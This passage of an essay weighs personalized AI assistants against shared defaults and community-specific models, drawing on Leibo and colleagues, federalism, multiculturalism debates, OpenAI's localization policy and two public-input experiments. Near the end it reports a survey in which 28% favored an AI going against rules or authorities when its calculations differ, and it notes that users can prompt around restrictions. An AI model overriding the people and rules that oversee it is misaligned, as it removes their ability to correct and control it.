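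Kirk and colleagues write that personalization requires collecting user data, and the amount depends on the method. An instruction to withhold verdicts reveals little, while an instruction to answer from an observant Muslim's perspective reveals the user's probable religion. A system with memory can accumulate details of the user's health, finances and relationships. The company holding this data must protect it from theft and comply with laws such as the European Union's data protection regulation. One study that Kirk and colleagues cite found that personalizing a digital assistant made people more willing to disclose personal information to it, so personalization may lead to further data collection.

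A developer can collect less data about users by asking them to set more themselves, but that takes effort, and many people never open the settings. Kirk and colleagues point out that the effort may fall unevenly, because members of minorities may have to spend time correcting an assistant that others can use without changes. They may also have to reveal more about themselves, since a user whose faith or dialect the model handles badly often has to mention it before the model can adapt.

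## Giving different communities different models

A community model is an assistant made for a nation, faith, language group or other community. Each member would have much less correcting to do, because the assistant would start from rules closer to their own. In the invented population, group A's assistant would give verdicts on contested moral questions, as rule R requires, and group B's would withhold them.

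### The argument that norms belong to communities

Some societies value bluntness as honesty, while others expect people to be indirect and help each other save face. People also disagree about whether it is fair to divide things equally, by need or by effort. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind but writing only for themselves, start from such differences in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. They doubt that there is one set of human values for a model to learn. They argue that a model should instead behave appropriately, which means following the norms of the setting and community it serves.

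They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and free of bias and coercion, would end up with the same values. They find this assumption in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should pursue what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster". If the axiom is true, at least one side in the dispute over rule R has made a mistake, and a good enough discussion would eventually reveal it.

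Leibo and colleagues compare the axiom to Euclid's postulate about parallel lines. Replacing that postulate gives a different but consistent geometry, which may suit a curved surface better than a flat one. A theory of AI safety can likewise do without convergence, and the researchers prefer one that does, partly because deep disagreements have survived more education, information and time to think. They add that people can't easily tell which of their own rules are vital to cooperation and which are local habits, since breaking either kind brings the same disapproval. They also fear that a search for the one correct set of values would become coercive toward people whose views did not fit it.

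The axiom concerns ideal conditions that nobody has ever met, so the history of disagreement does not refute it. But even if everyone would agree after a thousand years of discussion, a developer would still need a way to handle the disagreement until then.

Leibo and colleagues largely reject the distinction between fact and opinion, because communities also differ over what counts as good evidence. This step is more doubtful, since taken alone it could give a community that distrusts vaccines a claim to an assistant that casts doubt on them. But the researchers also separate disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values, and they call for managing conflict only in the second case. Community models require only that distinction, so a developer could let communities differ on euthanasia and still have every model give the same account of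 vaccines.

### Managing conflict among people who stay different

Leibo and colleagues want AI researchers to ask "How can we live together?" instead of how to align AI with human values. Members of a legislature can oppose each other on almost everything and still pass laws, because they follow the same procedures. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), an earlier paper by many of the same researchers, argues more generally that shared ways of resolving conflict, not deep shared values, hold a society together.

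The 2025 paper proposes four design principles:

- Contextual grounding: the system has information about its situation, such as the place, the people's social roles and local customs.
- Community customization: communities shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- Continual adaptation: the system keeps learning from approval and disapproval as norms change.
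- Polycentric governance: users, app developers, platforms and regulators each decide some questions, so no single body decides them all.

One of their examples compares an assistant for comedy writers with one for technical support. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from the first but not from the second, and a single assistant serving both will be bland everywhere. This is a good argument for adapting a model to the task, which companies can already do with standing instructions. It supports community models less strongly, because comedy writers in groups A and B may want much the same thing. The argument for community models depends on differences between groups, such as those over bluntness and fairness.

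### What federalism adds

Political thinkers made a similar case for dividing power between a central government and its states or provinces. McConnell (2024), a legal scholar, gives an example in *Why States Rather Than a Single Consolidated Nation?* Two states have 100 people each. In the first, 70 want to ban sports betting, and in the second, 40 do. A single national vote imposes the ban and displeases 90 people. If each state decides for itself, only 70 are displeased.

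The gain is larger in the invented population. Majority rule leaves 440 people with a rule they reject. Giving group A rule R and group B the opposite rule reduces that number to 200. These are the same people a system would misjudge if it guessed their wishes from their group.

Separate decisions never displease more people than a single vote would, if each community follows its own majority and people care only about the rule they live under. But they help only where a community's majority differs from the overall one. If 220 of the 400 people in group B supported R, both groups would choose R, and the 300 opponents would be no better off than under a single vote.

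McConnell adds that smaller units can try out new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Communities could likewise test different defaults and compare the results. He also describes the main limit on the argument, which comes from James Wilson, one of the framers of the US Constitution. Wilson held that states should govern matters whose effects stay within their borders and the national government should govern the rest. By that test, whether communities should set their own AI defaults depends on how far one person's settings affect other people, which the section after next examines.

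If a developer keeps dividing the population into smaller groups, it eventually reaches groups of one person, which is individual customization, and nobody has to live with a rule they reject. Defenders of community models therefore need a reason to stop at communities. One is that many people never open the settings, and their community's usual preference is a better guess for them than the whole population's. A community can also write detailed rules about mourning, diet or modesty that few members would have time to write for themselves. And a school or clinic may need one assistant for everybody it serves.

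The philosopher Will Kymlicka offers a reason based on fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on multiculturalism, he argues that a person's own culture makes her choices meaningful and supports her self-respect. A state cannot be neutral among cultures, since its schools have to teach in some language, and people born into a minority did not choose the resulting disadvantage. He concludes that the majority should share the burden of accommodating them. A developer is in a similar position because it has to set defaults, and these will feel more natural to some users than to others.

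### Separate models, adapted versions and published defaults

There are three ways to give communities different models:

| Arrangement | How it works | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model | The community trains its own model from the beginning | The community, or whoever pays for the training |
| Adapted version | A provider or its partner gives an existing model further training or standing instructions | The provider and the community together |
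| Published defaults | One model comes with several written sets of defaults, and each user picks one | Whoever writes the sets, then the user |

A separate model gives a community the most independence, but few communities can afford a good one, so most adapt an existing model. Leibo and colleagues consider this compatible with their view, and would have the original provider keep basic safety guardrails in the model while others adapt the standards it follows for appropriate behavior.

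Published defaults are closest to customization, but the user picks a complete set of rules that somebody has already written, tested and made public, so she can read what she is getting. She can also pick a set from a community she doesn't belong to. After its August 2025 study, OpenAI said that possible future work could "define multiple defaults, each reflecting different perspectives and value systems". One possible source of these defaults is Generative Social Choice, a method for finding a short slate of statements that together represent a population.

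### Models for nations, faiths and political outlooks

Several countries have built their own models, often to serve languages that commercial models handle badly. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, an open model trained on more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German. A public program in Singapore develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages.

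A model can speak a community's language without representing its views. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares models with public opinion in Asia and reports that Meta's Llama 3.2 represented opinion in Taiwan very poorly, whatever the language of the prompt. Models can also lack local knowledge. Before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, the Collective Intelligence Project, which produced *Democracy and AI*, tested models on practical questions about voting. Most gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt supplied the local context.

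Commercial developers have begun to localize their assistants. OpenAI started its OpenAI for Countries program in May 2025, aiming first for ten projects with countries or regions. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) listed how much the company would customize ChatGPT as one of the big open questions. OpenAI partly answered that question in February 2026, when *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) reported that the company was piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, built around local curricula and teaching methods, and was exploring pilots elsewhere.

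The same statement says that in every deployment, OpenAI refuses to let its models enable severe harms such as persecution, mass surveillance or terrorism, or be used to manipulate people or erode civic participation. In products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, localization may change language or tone, but "it cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

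These limits permit much less than Leibo and colleagues propose. OpenAI treats ChatGPT's reserve on moral questions as part of objectivity, and localization may not override objectivity. Even if a country's citizens overwhelmingly supported rule R, the country probably could not make moral verdicts the national default in ChatGPT, although each citizen could still ask for them.

On the day OpenAI published its limits, Semafor reported on a project that may test them. OpenAI was working with G42, an Emirati AI conglomerate, on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version for UAE*). It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. OpenAI would still offer its global version in the country, with restrictions where the law required them. According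 to one unnamed person who had worked on the project, the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. This does not show that OpenAI had agreed to that. However, OpenAI's rule protecting the balance of facts covers consumer products, so it may not apply to a version for government staff.

Other groups have built assistants around shared beliefs. Magisterium AI, from the company Longbeard, answers questions using Catholic Church documents. Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, offers a chatbot called Arya as an alternative to the large companies' assistants and their values. People choose to use these services, whereas most are born into their nation.

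### Minorities within communities

Giving each group its own model changes who loses, which the total of 200 does not show. The 320 opponents of R in group B gain from having their own model, and the 120 opponents in group A get R either way. But the 80 supporters of R in group B, who would have won a vote of the whole population, now lose because the developer counted them with the rest of group B.

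Political philosophers call people like them minorities within minorities, which is also the title of a standard collection on their rights. James Madison argued that people in this position have more to fear from a small community than from a large one, because a group intent on oppressing others is more likely to form a majority in one state than in a whole nation, where it has many rivals. The Cato Institute likewise warns that federalism can let local majorities oppress local minorities, and concludes that federalism's effect on liberty depends on circumstances and on how the institutions work.

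Most objections to community models are objections to limits, which users cannot change, rather than to defaults, which they can. If the community's rule is a default, the 80 people in group B can ask for verdicts and the 120 in group A can turn them off, with only a moment's effort. If it is a limit, they have to live with it for as long as they use that model.

Defaults can still do some harm. Someone may not want her family to see that she has changed the setting, and people who never open the settings get their community's rule even if they disagree with it. A developer also has to know which community a user belongs to, and guessing or asking brings back the errors and privacy problems of personalization.

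A community that looks uniform from the outside may be several communities. *TALES* (2025), a study of stories that language models wrote about India, found frequent misrepresentations of Indian cultures, which were worse in languages with less training data and for people from less well-known regions. The researchers criticize work that divides the world into Western and non-Western contexts, as if all non-Western people shared a culture. A single model for India could repeat this mistake on a smaller scale if it worked well for Hindi speakers in Delhi but badly for speakers of a less common language in the northeast.

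### People who belong to several communities

In the invented population, everyone belongs to exactly one group. Real people have a nationality, often a religion, one or more languages, a profession and a political outlook. A Catholic nurse in Estonia who speaks Russian at home could reasonably expect an assistant to follow the norms of her country, her church, her language group or her hospital. When she asks about assisted dying, those norms may conflict.

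Jeremy Waldron thinks theories like Kymlicka's are wrong about how people live. Trade, empire and migration have mixed cultures for centuries, and Americans draw on the Bible, Roman mythology and the Grimms' fairy tales without belonging to a single culture that contains all three. In his view, people need cultural materials, but these don't have to come from one culture. Protecting a supposedly pure version of a culture can also keep it from changing. A community model could prevent such change if its builders trained it on old texts and seldom revised it.

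Kymlicka replies that cultures remain distinct even when they borrow from each other. People can take words from another language and still speak their own, and ideas from elsewhere become meaningful once they enter a society's shared language and practices. He wants minorities to be able to continue their practices for as long as they wish, but he does not want to stop those practices from changing.

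Software can accommodate mixed membership more easily than a government can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) describes proposals by Karl Renner and Otto Bauer, who wanted scattered cultural minorities to govern some of their own affairs without a territory. A person would remain a member wherever she lived. Published defaults could work similarly. The nurse might use her hospital's rules at work and her church's at home, or take most of her defaults from one community and a few from another. But the more she mixes them, the closer she comes to writing her own settings, and the less the community contributes.

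### Who speaks for the community

A developer writing a community's rules needs someone to tell it what they should be. For a country, it is likely to ask the government. OpenAI, for example, invited interested countries to get in touch through their representatives. Ministers can sign contracts and, in a democracy, have a claim to speak for the public, but they do not speak for citizens who voted against them.

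Religious and ethnic groups usually have no elected government, so a developer may turn to their most prominent leaders. The philosopher Yael Tamir warns that such leaders suppress dissent to present a united front, and that women typically lose as a result, according to Times Higher Education's *Women and minority positions*. She adds that group rights tend to serve conservative members best. An assistant that answers from official Catholic documents has a clear source for its positions, but it will represent the Church's view on contraception, which many Catholics reject.

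Tamir was responding to Susan Moller Okin, who argued that special rights for cultural groups can strengthen men's control over women. In *Varied Moral World*, Parekh reads Okin as saying that minorities should generally get such rights only after they have reformed their own practices. He considers this impractical and dangerous, and warns outsiders against assuming that a custom is oppressive. Some Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands, he writes, freely wore headscarves, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show boys at school how they wished to be treated. A developer that overruled a community's leaders on behalf of its women could also misjudge what those women want.

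Asking members directly avoids some of these difficulties. A developer could run a public-input experiment inside each community, let participants answer privately, and report the votes of women, younger people and regional minorities separately. The results would probably show splits like those in the whole population, since group A itself is divided over rule R. They would at least help the developer estimate how many people a proposed community rule fails to represent.

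### When a government invokes local values

A government may describe its own interests as its people's values. China's rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". In places where criticizing the government is a crime, people's silence about it in a survey is not good evidence that they want their AI assistant to stay silent too.

This is awkward for Leibo and colleagues, because the absence of violent conflict can result from fear. They acknowledge that coercion can help keep a society stable, and cite the federal enforcement of school desegregation in the United States, which many people came to accept only under pressure. A dictator can use coercion for worse ends. Someone who judged a model only by whether it kept the peace might approve of one that helped a government silence its critics.

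They can reply with their principle of polycentric governance. They regard the concentration of overwhelming power in one person or group as the fundamental danger, and want authority spread over many overlapping bodies. A model that repeats a monarchy's political line violates this principle even if the country is calm. However, the principle does not settle what a developer should do when a government has already taken the other bodies' power and demands compliance as a condition of entering the market.

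OpenAI's promise to disclose legally required omissions would help users in such a country. Albergotti imagines someone asking about gay rights where the law bans promoting LGBTQ+ content. ChatGPT might reply that the request violates local law, so the user would know that the government, not the facts, had determined the answer. Slant is harder to disclose than omission, because an answer that flatters a ruler through its emphasis has no missing content for a notice to identify.

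Censorship through a model may also be less effective than governments expect. Albergotti notes that users can sometimes get around a model's restrictions through their prompts, and that open models are becoming small enough to run on a phone, beyond a provider's control. These open models help people who know they exist and are willing to risk using them.

### Freedom to leave

Some philosophers would protect dissenters mainly by letting them leave. In McConnell's example, satisfaction rises further if gamblers move to the state that allows betting and opponents of gambling move to the other state. Vallier (2018), in *Exit, Voice, and Public Reason*, argues that the possibility of leaving also pressures governments to change their laws, and sometimes works better than discussion. If the 80 supporters of R in group B switched to group A's assistant, whoever maintained group B's assistant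 might reconsider the rule.

Chandran Kukathas goes further, arguing that individuals should be free to form and leave associations, and that the state should be indifferent to what cultural groups do internally and give them no special rights. He accepts that this means tolerating "communities which bring up children unschooled and illiterate". His critics find this unacceptable because children did not choose the group and cannot realistically leave it. Okin made a similar point about girls and women, who may lack the education, money or confidence to leave.

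Leaving a model is usually much easier than leaving a country or a faith, so the argument from exit is stronger for models. That argument weakens when a religious school chooses its pupils' assistant or a government blocks every assistant but one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when people sort themselves by moving between states, those who are less mobile and have costly needs may end up worse off. Speakers of a small language may likewise have only one assistant that understands them well.

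People also need to know that alternatives exist. A community model could discourage its users from leaving by disparaging other sources or refusing to discuss life outside the community. Anthropic's rule that Claude should be willing to tell people what it cannot help with would partly guard against this.

### A common floor of rights

In most federations, people can move to another state, and the central government also protects their rights against the states. A provider could similarly set limits that no community may remove. OpenAI's rules for all deployments are limits of this kind, as are the guardrails that Leibo and colleagues would keep in the original model.

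The political theorist Frank Lovett suggests a test that could help decide what belongs in the floor. He would not accommodate practices that directly involve domination, where one person or group can interfere arbitrarily in another's choices. He would consider accommodating other practices, even if outsiders dislike them. By this test, a community could have its assistant recommend modest dress or avoid crude language, but not report a wife's questions to her husband.

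Some evidence suggests that a modest floor would have wide support. The Collective Intelligence Project held six rounds of online discussion in 2025 with more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries. Participants across cultures favored transparency, explanations, a way to challenge decisions, and guardrails on automated decision-making, but they differed by region and culture on other matters. The agreement may be weaker than it appears, because people who support transparency in general might not vote for it if it exposed their own government's censorship.

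The floor also raises a problem for Leibo and colleagues' theory. They borrow from the philosopher Michael Walzer a distinction between thick morality, the detailed code of a particular community, and thin morality, the few general principles that supposedly apply everywhere. They argue that even minimal rules for an AI reflect the thick assumptions of the people who write them. If so, the guardrails in the original model will build its provider's assumptions into every community's version.

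They answer the related charge of relativism by saying that rules such as the condemnation of war crimes need not be timeless truths. Societies can defend such rules on practical grounds, because the rules keep groups with different values from destroying one another. This defense works best for a short list of rules. A ban on helping with persecution protects every group that might someday be the target. Equal treatment of women within a religious community is harder to justify as a way to keep peace between communities, so someone who wants it in the floor will probably have to argue that it is right.

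## What the participants in the experiments favored

Two of the experiments that OpenAI funded in 2023 came close to testing whether people prefer personalization or a shared default. In Inclusive.AI, participants voted on how an image generator should change. In Generative Social Choice, participants described the rules that chatbot personalization should follow. Most participants in both accepted some personalization, but neither experiment had them choose directly between personalization and a better shared default.

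### Inclusive.AI and the nurse helping a CEO

In *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues sought the views of people whom AI developers rarely consult. The 102 participants in the first round came from countries in the Global South, such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. The second round was for blind people living in the United States. To show why blind users might want a say, the researchers cite Be My Eyes, an app that helps blind people find out what is in front of a camera. The app had recently introduced an AI feature that would not describe the people in a picture. Users had relied on such descriptions, and many protested because nobody had discussed the change with them.

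Each participant first saw an image that OpenAI's DALL-E had made from the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO". Image generators often draw the nurse as a woman and the CEO as a man, although the prompt mentions neither's sex. A chatbot asked participants whether they wanted the scene presented differently and helped them explain what mattered to them. They then discussed the subject with one another in an online forum and voted on four proposals:

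- Keep the current model unchanged.
- Give the model more information about the user.
- Have the model track each user's preferences and act on them.
- Attach specific flags or tags to requests.

The proposals to use more information and to track preferences are forms of personalization. The proposal about flags is vaguer, but presumably a request would carry a label for the kind of picture the user wants, which is closer to customization.

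The voting platform imitated a decentralized autonomous organization, an online group that makes decisions by votes recorded on a blockchain. Members vote with tokens, and some often hold far more than others. The researchers tested whether the voting method and the distribution of tokens mattered by randomly assigning each participant to one of four conditions. Participants voted either by ranking the proposals or by quadratic voting, and either everyone received the same number of tokens or a fifth of the group received 80% of them, as if they had been early adopters.

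In a group of 25 people with 2,500 tokens, the unequal split gives 5 people 400 tokens each and the other 20 people 25 tokens each. Quadratic voting reduces this advantage from sixteenfold to fourfold, because 400 tokens are enough for 20 votes on a single proposal and 25 tokens are enough for 5.

### How the votes came out

*Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both rounds. The table shows what share of their tokens participants put on each proposal, on average.

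| Round and condition | People | Current model | More user information | Track preferences | Flags or tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global South: quadratic, equal | 26 | 16% | 16% | 32% | 26% |
| Global South: quadratic, 20/80 | 24 | 9% | 15% | 34% | 26% |
| Global South: ranked, equal | 27 | 15% | 25% | 32% | 21% |
| Global South: ranked, 20/80 | 25 | 11% | 28% | 30% | 23% |
| Blind US users: quadratic, equal | 20 | 12% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
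| Blind US users: quadratic, 20/80 | 19 | 11% | 21% | 32% | 34% |
| Blind US users: ranked, equal | 18 | 5% | 18% | 36% | 41% |
| Blind US users: ranked, 20/80 | 18 | 11% | 28% | 38% | 22% |

In most rows the shares add up to less than 100%, perhaps because some participants left tokens unspent or did not vote.

Among participants from the Global South, tracking preferences was the most popular option in all four conditions. Its lead over the runner-up was only 2 to 7 percentage points, which could easily be chance in a group of about 25, but the same result in four separate groups is better evidence. Among blind participants, flags or tags led in three conditions and tracking in one. But averaged over all 75 blind participants, the two options were nearly tied, at 33.5% for tracking and 32.7% for flags or tags.

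According to the original report's abstract, different voting arrangements produced different winners. The averages for blind participants fit that claim, but those for the Global South seem not to. However, the proposal with the highest average share may not win, because the average weights all participants equally, regardless of how many tokens they hold. Suppose that in the group of 25, the 5 people with 400 tokens each put everything on flags, and the 20 people with 25 tokens each put everything on tracking. The average share for tracking is then 80%. If each token counts as one vote, flags win by 2,000 to 500. Under quadratic voting, the two tie at 100 votes each.

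The statistical evidence that the voting arrangement changed what people supported is weak. In the first round, participants who used quadratic voting put about 11 percentage points less on the proposal to use more information about users. If the voting method had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time (a p-value of about 0.02). The p-value rose to 0.11 when Sharma and colleagues allowed for the possibility that the method's effect depended on how the tokens were distributed. The method had no significant effect in the second round. Sharma and colleagues describe the distribution of tokens as having a significant effect in that round, but the p-value was 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

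### What the ballot left out

Participants could vote to keep the existing model, whose picture they had just spent a session criticizing, or to have the model adapt in one of three ways. The existing model was the only shared default they could choose, so they could not vote for a different rule for everyone, such as drawing half of all nurses as men.

Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 people in the invented population want each user to decide whether the assistant gives moral verdicts, 260 want it to give verdicts to everyone, and 240 want it to withhold them from everyone. A developer whose assistant currently withholds verdicts asks people to choose between the current behavior and individual settings. The 260 people will probably choose individual settings, which at least let them get verdicts themselves. Individual settings would then get 760 votes, although only 500 people wanted them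 most.

Inclusive.AI most clearly shows that participants wanted something to change. In every condition, they put an average of between 5% and 16% of their tokens on the current model. Someone with no preference who split the tokens evenly would have put 25% on it.

In their comments, some participants described shared defaults. One American thought pictures should match the statistics and noted that "86% of nurses are women". Another participant wanted the generator to produce several images, varying the sex and race of the people at random, so that users could pick one. This combines a shared default with individual choice, since everyone would get the same mix of pictures and the generator would not need to know anything about the user. The researchers say they drew the ballot options from participants' discussions, but they wrote the ballot themselves, and participants could not add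 proposals.

A more recent study, *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* (Richter, Krügel and Uhl, 2026), distinguishes three possible shared defaults for such pictures. If 86% of nurses are women, a generator that reflects real proportions would draw about 86 women in every 100 pictures of a nurse. One that shows equal proportions would draw 50, and one that actively promotes diversity might draw even fewer, to challenge the stereotype. Users preferred real proportions.

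If Inclusive.AI had offered real proportions as an option, participants might have given it many of the tokens they gave to tracking. But real proportions vary by country. One participant from the Global South said that all the nurses in their country were women, so the picture was right. A single worldwide figure would be wrong for both this participant and the American who cited 86%. A developer following real proportions would probably need a separate default for each country, which is a mild form of community model.

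Even people who favored personalization did not necessarily want much of it. Some participants worried that if a generator tailored its pictures too closely to a user's profile, the user would see less of other cultures and races, and others worried about privacy. Tracking preferences could make both problems worse, and the wording on the ballot did not say whether users could refuse tracking.

### How far to trust the Inclusive.AI results

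Neither group of participants was typical of the places it came from. Across both rounds, 73% had at least a bachelor's degree and 52% used tools such as ChatGPT or DALL-E almost every day. Such frequent users are probably more comfortable with an AI system that remembers their preferences.

Sharma and colleagues report that participants in the United States wanted the AI to be entirely accurate or open about its mistakes, while those in the Global South were more willing to accept a middle ground. They present this as a difference between the two populations, but the American participants were blind. People who cannot see a picture have to rely on the system's description of it, so blindness could explain the demand for accuracy at least as well as nationality does. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed sighted Americans or blind people in the Global South.

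Talking to a chatbot before voting may also have affected people's answers. The researchers noticed that participants expressed more conflicting opinions to one another than to the AI, and suggest this could be because language models tend to agree with their users. If so, the first stage may have strengthened the opinions people already held, and the forum discussion would have had to undo this.

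Participants rated the process 6.2 out of 7 for being enjoyable or meaningful and 5.8 for whether they would trust it to reflect public consensus. They found quadratic voting fairer than ranking but rated it lower for participatory democracy and civil liberties. Quadratic voting with equal tokens came out best overall. Sharma told her university, Penn State, in *Democratic approach to challenge, improve AI tools* that the aim was to balance majority rule with the protection of minorities.

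These ratings show that people approve of this way of deciding, but not necessarily of the decision itself. One blind participant doubted that developers would act on the vote, citing commercial pressure, lack of time and the feeling that disabled users' needs are too much work.

The published totals for the experiment don't agree. The original report gives 183 participants, including 81 in the second round. The 2026 paper gives 177, because it includes only 75 in the second round. The University of Illinois project page, *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI*, gives 235. The researchers also ran a pilot with 56 people, which probably explains most of the gap, although 183 and 56 make 239. Both papers give the same percentages for age, sex and ethnicity, and these fit a sample of 184. Their figures for the Global South also match, so the uncertainty mainly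 concerns a few people in the second round.

### Generative Social Choice

Fish, Gölz and colleagues asked about personalization more directly in *Generative Social Choice*. On November 1 and 2, 2023, they surveyed 100 US residents, chosen to match the population by age, sex and race. Chatbots at the time did not remember earlier conversations, so most participants were judging something they had never used.

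The survey explained what personalization could mean and described three situations:

- A user asks for last week's news, and the chatbot knows that she mostly reads outlets that support one political party. Should it concentrate on those outlets?
- A user who seems to suffer from depression asks about the Second World War. Should the chatbot treat the subject more gently than usual?
- A woman asks whether to drink red or white wine with fish, after mentioning nausea and fatigue in earlier conversations. Should the chatbot bring up the possibility that she is pregnant?

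Participants then wrote about the advantages and drawbacks of personalization and the rules they would impose on every chatbot company. The researchers used GPT-4 to turn these answers into five statements that together should represent the whole group. Each statement gives a rule, a reason and an example. The five rules are, in brief:

1. Users should control how much the chatbot personalizes its answers and what data they supply.
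2. Users should always be able to choose whether the chatbot remembers their data.
3. The chatbot should put users' privacy and the security of their data first.
4. The chatbot should not give false or misleading information.
5. The chatbot should emphasize privacy and collect data only with the user's consent.

None of the statements is against personalization. All except the fourth combine privacy with some form of user control, which favors letting users customize the system over having it infer what they want. The fourth would limit personalization, because it would apply to every user regardless of preference. Under it, a chatbot could speak gently to a depressed user about the war but could not understate the number of deaths.

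Fish and colleagues were surprised by how much people agreed. In their written answers, 61 of the 100 participants mentioned privacy or data security, 38 suggested user control, and 72 mentioned at least one of these. Forty-eight mentioned truthfulness. The researchers believe nothing in their introduction steered people toward privacy. That seems doubtful, because a chatbot that infers from scattered remarks that a woman may be pregnant is likely to make people think about privacy.

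Participants also rated six example statements that GPT-4 had written before it saw any of their answers. One was that chatbots should always offer an opt-out because "mandatory personalization disregards user autonomy". Forty-nine people felt that this captured their opinion perfectly, and only three felt that it did so poorly or not at all. People who like personalization and people who dislike it can both support this rule, because those who dislike it can opt out. But the rule does not satisfy someone who thinks chatbots should give everyone the same news.

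### The guarantee of representation

An ordinary summary of 100 people's opinions might repeat the most common view five times or give too much space to unusual ones. Fish and colleagues designed their method to prevent this. It works in five rounds:

1. GPT-4 writes candidate statements, mostly from the answers of people who seem to think alike.
2. GPT-4 predicts how each participant would rate each candidate, from "not at all" to "perfectly".
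3. The software looks at the twentieth-highest rating that each candidate would get and picks the candidate for which this rating is highest. That ensures that at least 20 people like the statement at least that much.
4. It assigns the statement to the 20 people who like it most and removes them from the pool. The next round starts with the 80 people who remain, and so on until everyone has a statement.

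The researchers proved that the result has a property they call balanced justified representation. Suppose at least 20 of the 100 people would all rate the same statement "perfectly", even if no one has written it yet. Then at least one of them must end up with a statement she rates "perfectly". The same holds for every lower rating.

This follows from the first round in which the software removes a member of this group. All 20 members are still in the pool when that round begins, so the software could have chosen the statement they all love, whose twentieth-highest rating would be "perfectly". The statement it chose had a twentieth-highest rating at least as good, and the software removed the 20 people who liked that statement most, so all 20, including the member of the group, must rate it "perfectly".

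Under this guarantee, the other 19 members of the group could still receive statements they dislike, and a group of 19 gets no protection. The guarantee also assumes that GPT-4 finds the best possible statement and predicts everyone's ratings correctly. In a test on participants' real ratings, GPT-4 assigned the correct rating an average probability of between 25% and 40%, depending on the rating, compared with 20% for a blind guess among the five. Its predictions were usually no more than one step off, which is useful but far from the perfect knowledge that the proof requires.

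If GPT-4 did well enough, the absence of a statement against personalization is some evidence that fewer than 20 of the 100 people would have chosen such a statement above all others. This evidence is weaker because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to begin every statement with the words "The most important rule for chatbot personalization is", an awkward opening for a rule that chatbots should not be personalized. The question, which came from OpenAI's call for proposals, also took some personalization for granted by asking how far it should go.

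### What it means that 93 felt represented

To check the five statements, Fish and colleagues showed them to another 100 US residents. These people read a short introduction to chatbots, but not the three situations, and rated how well each statement captured their "full opinion regarding chatbot personalization". The researchers then assigned 20 people to each statement so that the ratings were as high as possible. Seventy-five people felt their assigned statement captured their opinion perfectly, 18 mostly, 6 somewhat and 1 not at all.

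This is good evidence that GPT-4 did not invent the statements and that they appealed to people who had not helped to write them. But none of the 100 people rated another statement above the one assigned to them, so 93 is the number who thought at least one of the five statements mostly or perfectly captured their opinion. That is easier to achieve than getting 93 people to accept one rule.

It is also hard to disagree with a statement that a chatbot should protect privacy or tell the truth. Fewer people might agree about what a chatbot should do with a user's data once the user has consented. Among the seven people who felt less well represented, four did not trust companies to respect users' choices about privacy or keep their data safe, while three thought the benefits of using all available data outweighed the risks. Addressing these complaints would require opposite changes, so no revision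 would have satisfied everyone.

A developer can learn more from this result about whose data a chatbot may use than about how it should answer contested questions. A person can want control over her data and also want every assistant to keep its opinion on euthanasia to itself. Of the three situations in the survey, only the one about partisan news is close to that kind of disagreement, and none of the five statements takes a position on it.

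In the 2025 revision of the paper, the researchers replaced chatbot personalization with abortion policy. On that topic, 84 of 100 people felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by the five statements. The method can therefore describe a population's views on a deeply divisive question, but it does not resolve the disagreement. If two of the five statements contradict each other, a developer could use them to write two sets of defaults for users to choose from, but could not build both into one shared default.

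### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Inclusive.AI's participants from the Global South put the most tokens on having the system track their preferences, while the American participants in Generative Social Choice wanted to decide what a chatbot could remember. These results are compatible if people want a system to learn about them but also want to be able to stop it. The results may also differ because of the countries or the topics, since one experiment was about pictures of nurses and the other was about conversations about health.

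The wording probably contributed to the difference too. Inclusive.AI presented tracking as a way to fix a biased picture and did not mention its disadvantages, whereas Generative Social Choice asked people to discuss the disadvantages before proposing any rules. A developer relying only on Inclusive.AI might turn tracking on for everyone, while one relying only on Generative Social Choice might keep it off until the user agreed.

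### Studies of political videos and everyday attitudes

A separate experiment with the Inclusive.AI tool examined how language models should handle political videos. Researchers compared the priorities of 114 US internet users with those of experts. Both groups considered the speaker's emotions and position important, along with subjective matters such as the speaker's composure and who supports or opposes what. But the experts emphasized emotion and narrative more, while the public gave more weight to factual clarity, objectivity and emotional neutrality.

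The public's priorities suggest support for a common standard, since a fact about a speech does not change with the viewer's politics. They also fit OpenAI's and Anthropic's default of reserve. However, people who want neutral descriptions for themselves may not mind if other users ask for partisan ones.

In the Collective Intelligence Project's 2025 Global Dialogues, held with people in more than 70 countries, 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, and 28% thought that an AI system should go against existing rules or authorities when its calculations favor a different course. These figures measure how much people trust AI, not whether they want it to treat everyone alike. A person who trusts an assistant's judgment might want it to give everyone the same good advice or to work out what suits her.

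Forty-seven percent of participants reported that talking to AI chatbots makes them feel more certain about their beliefs. This suggests caution in relying on users' preferences. If an assistant makes people more confident in the views they already hold, they may become more satisfied with its settings without having any better reason to be.

### What participants could choose

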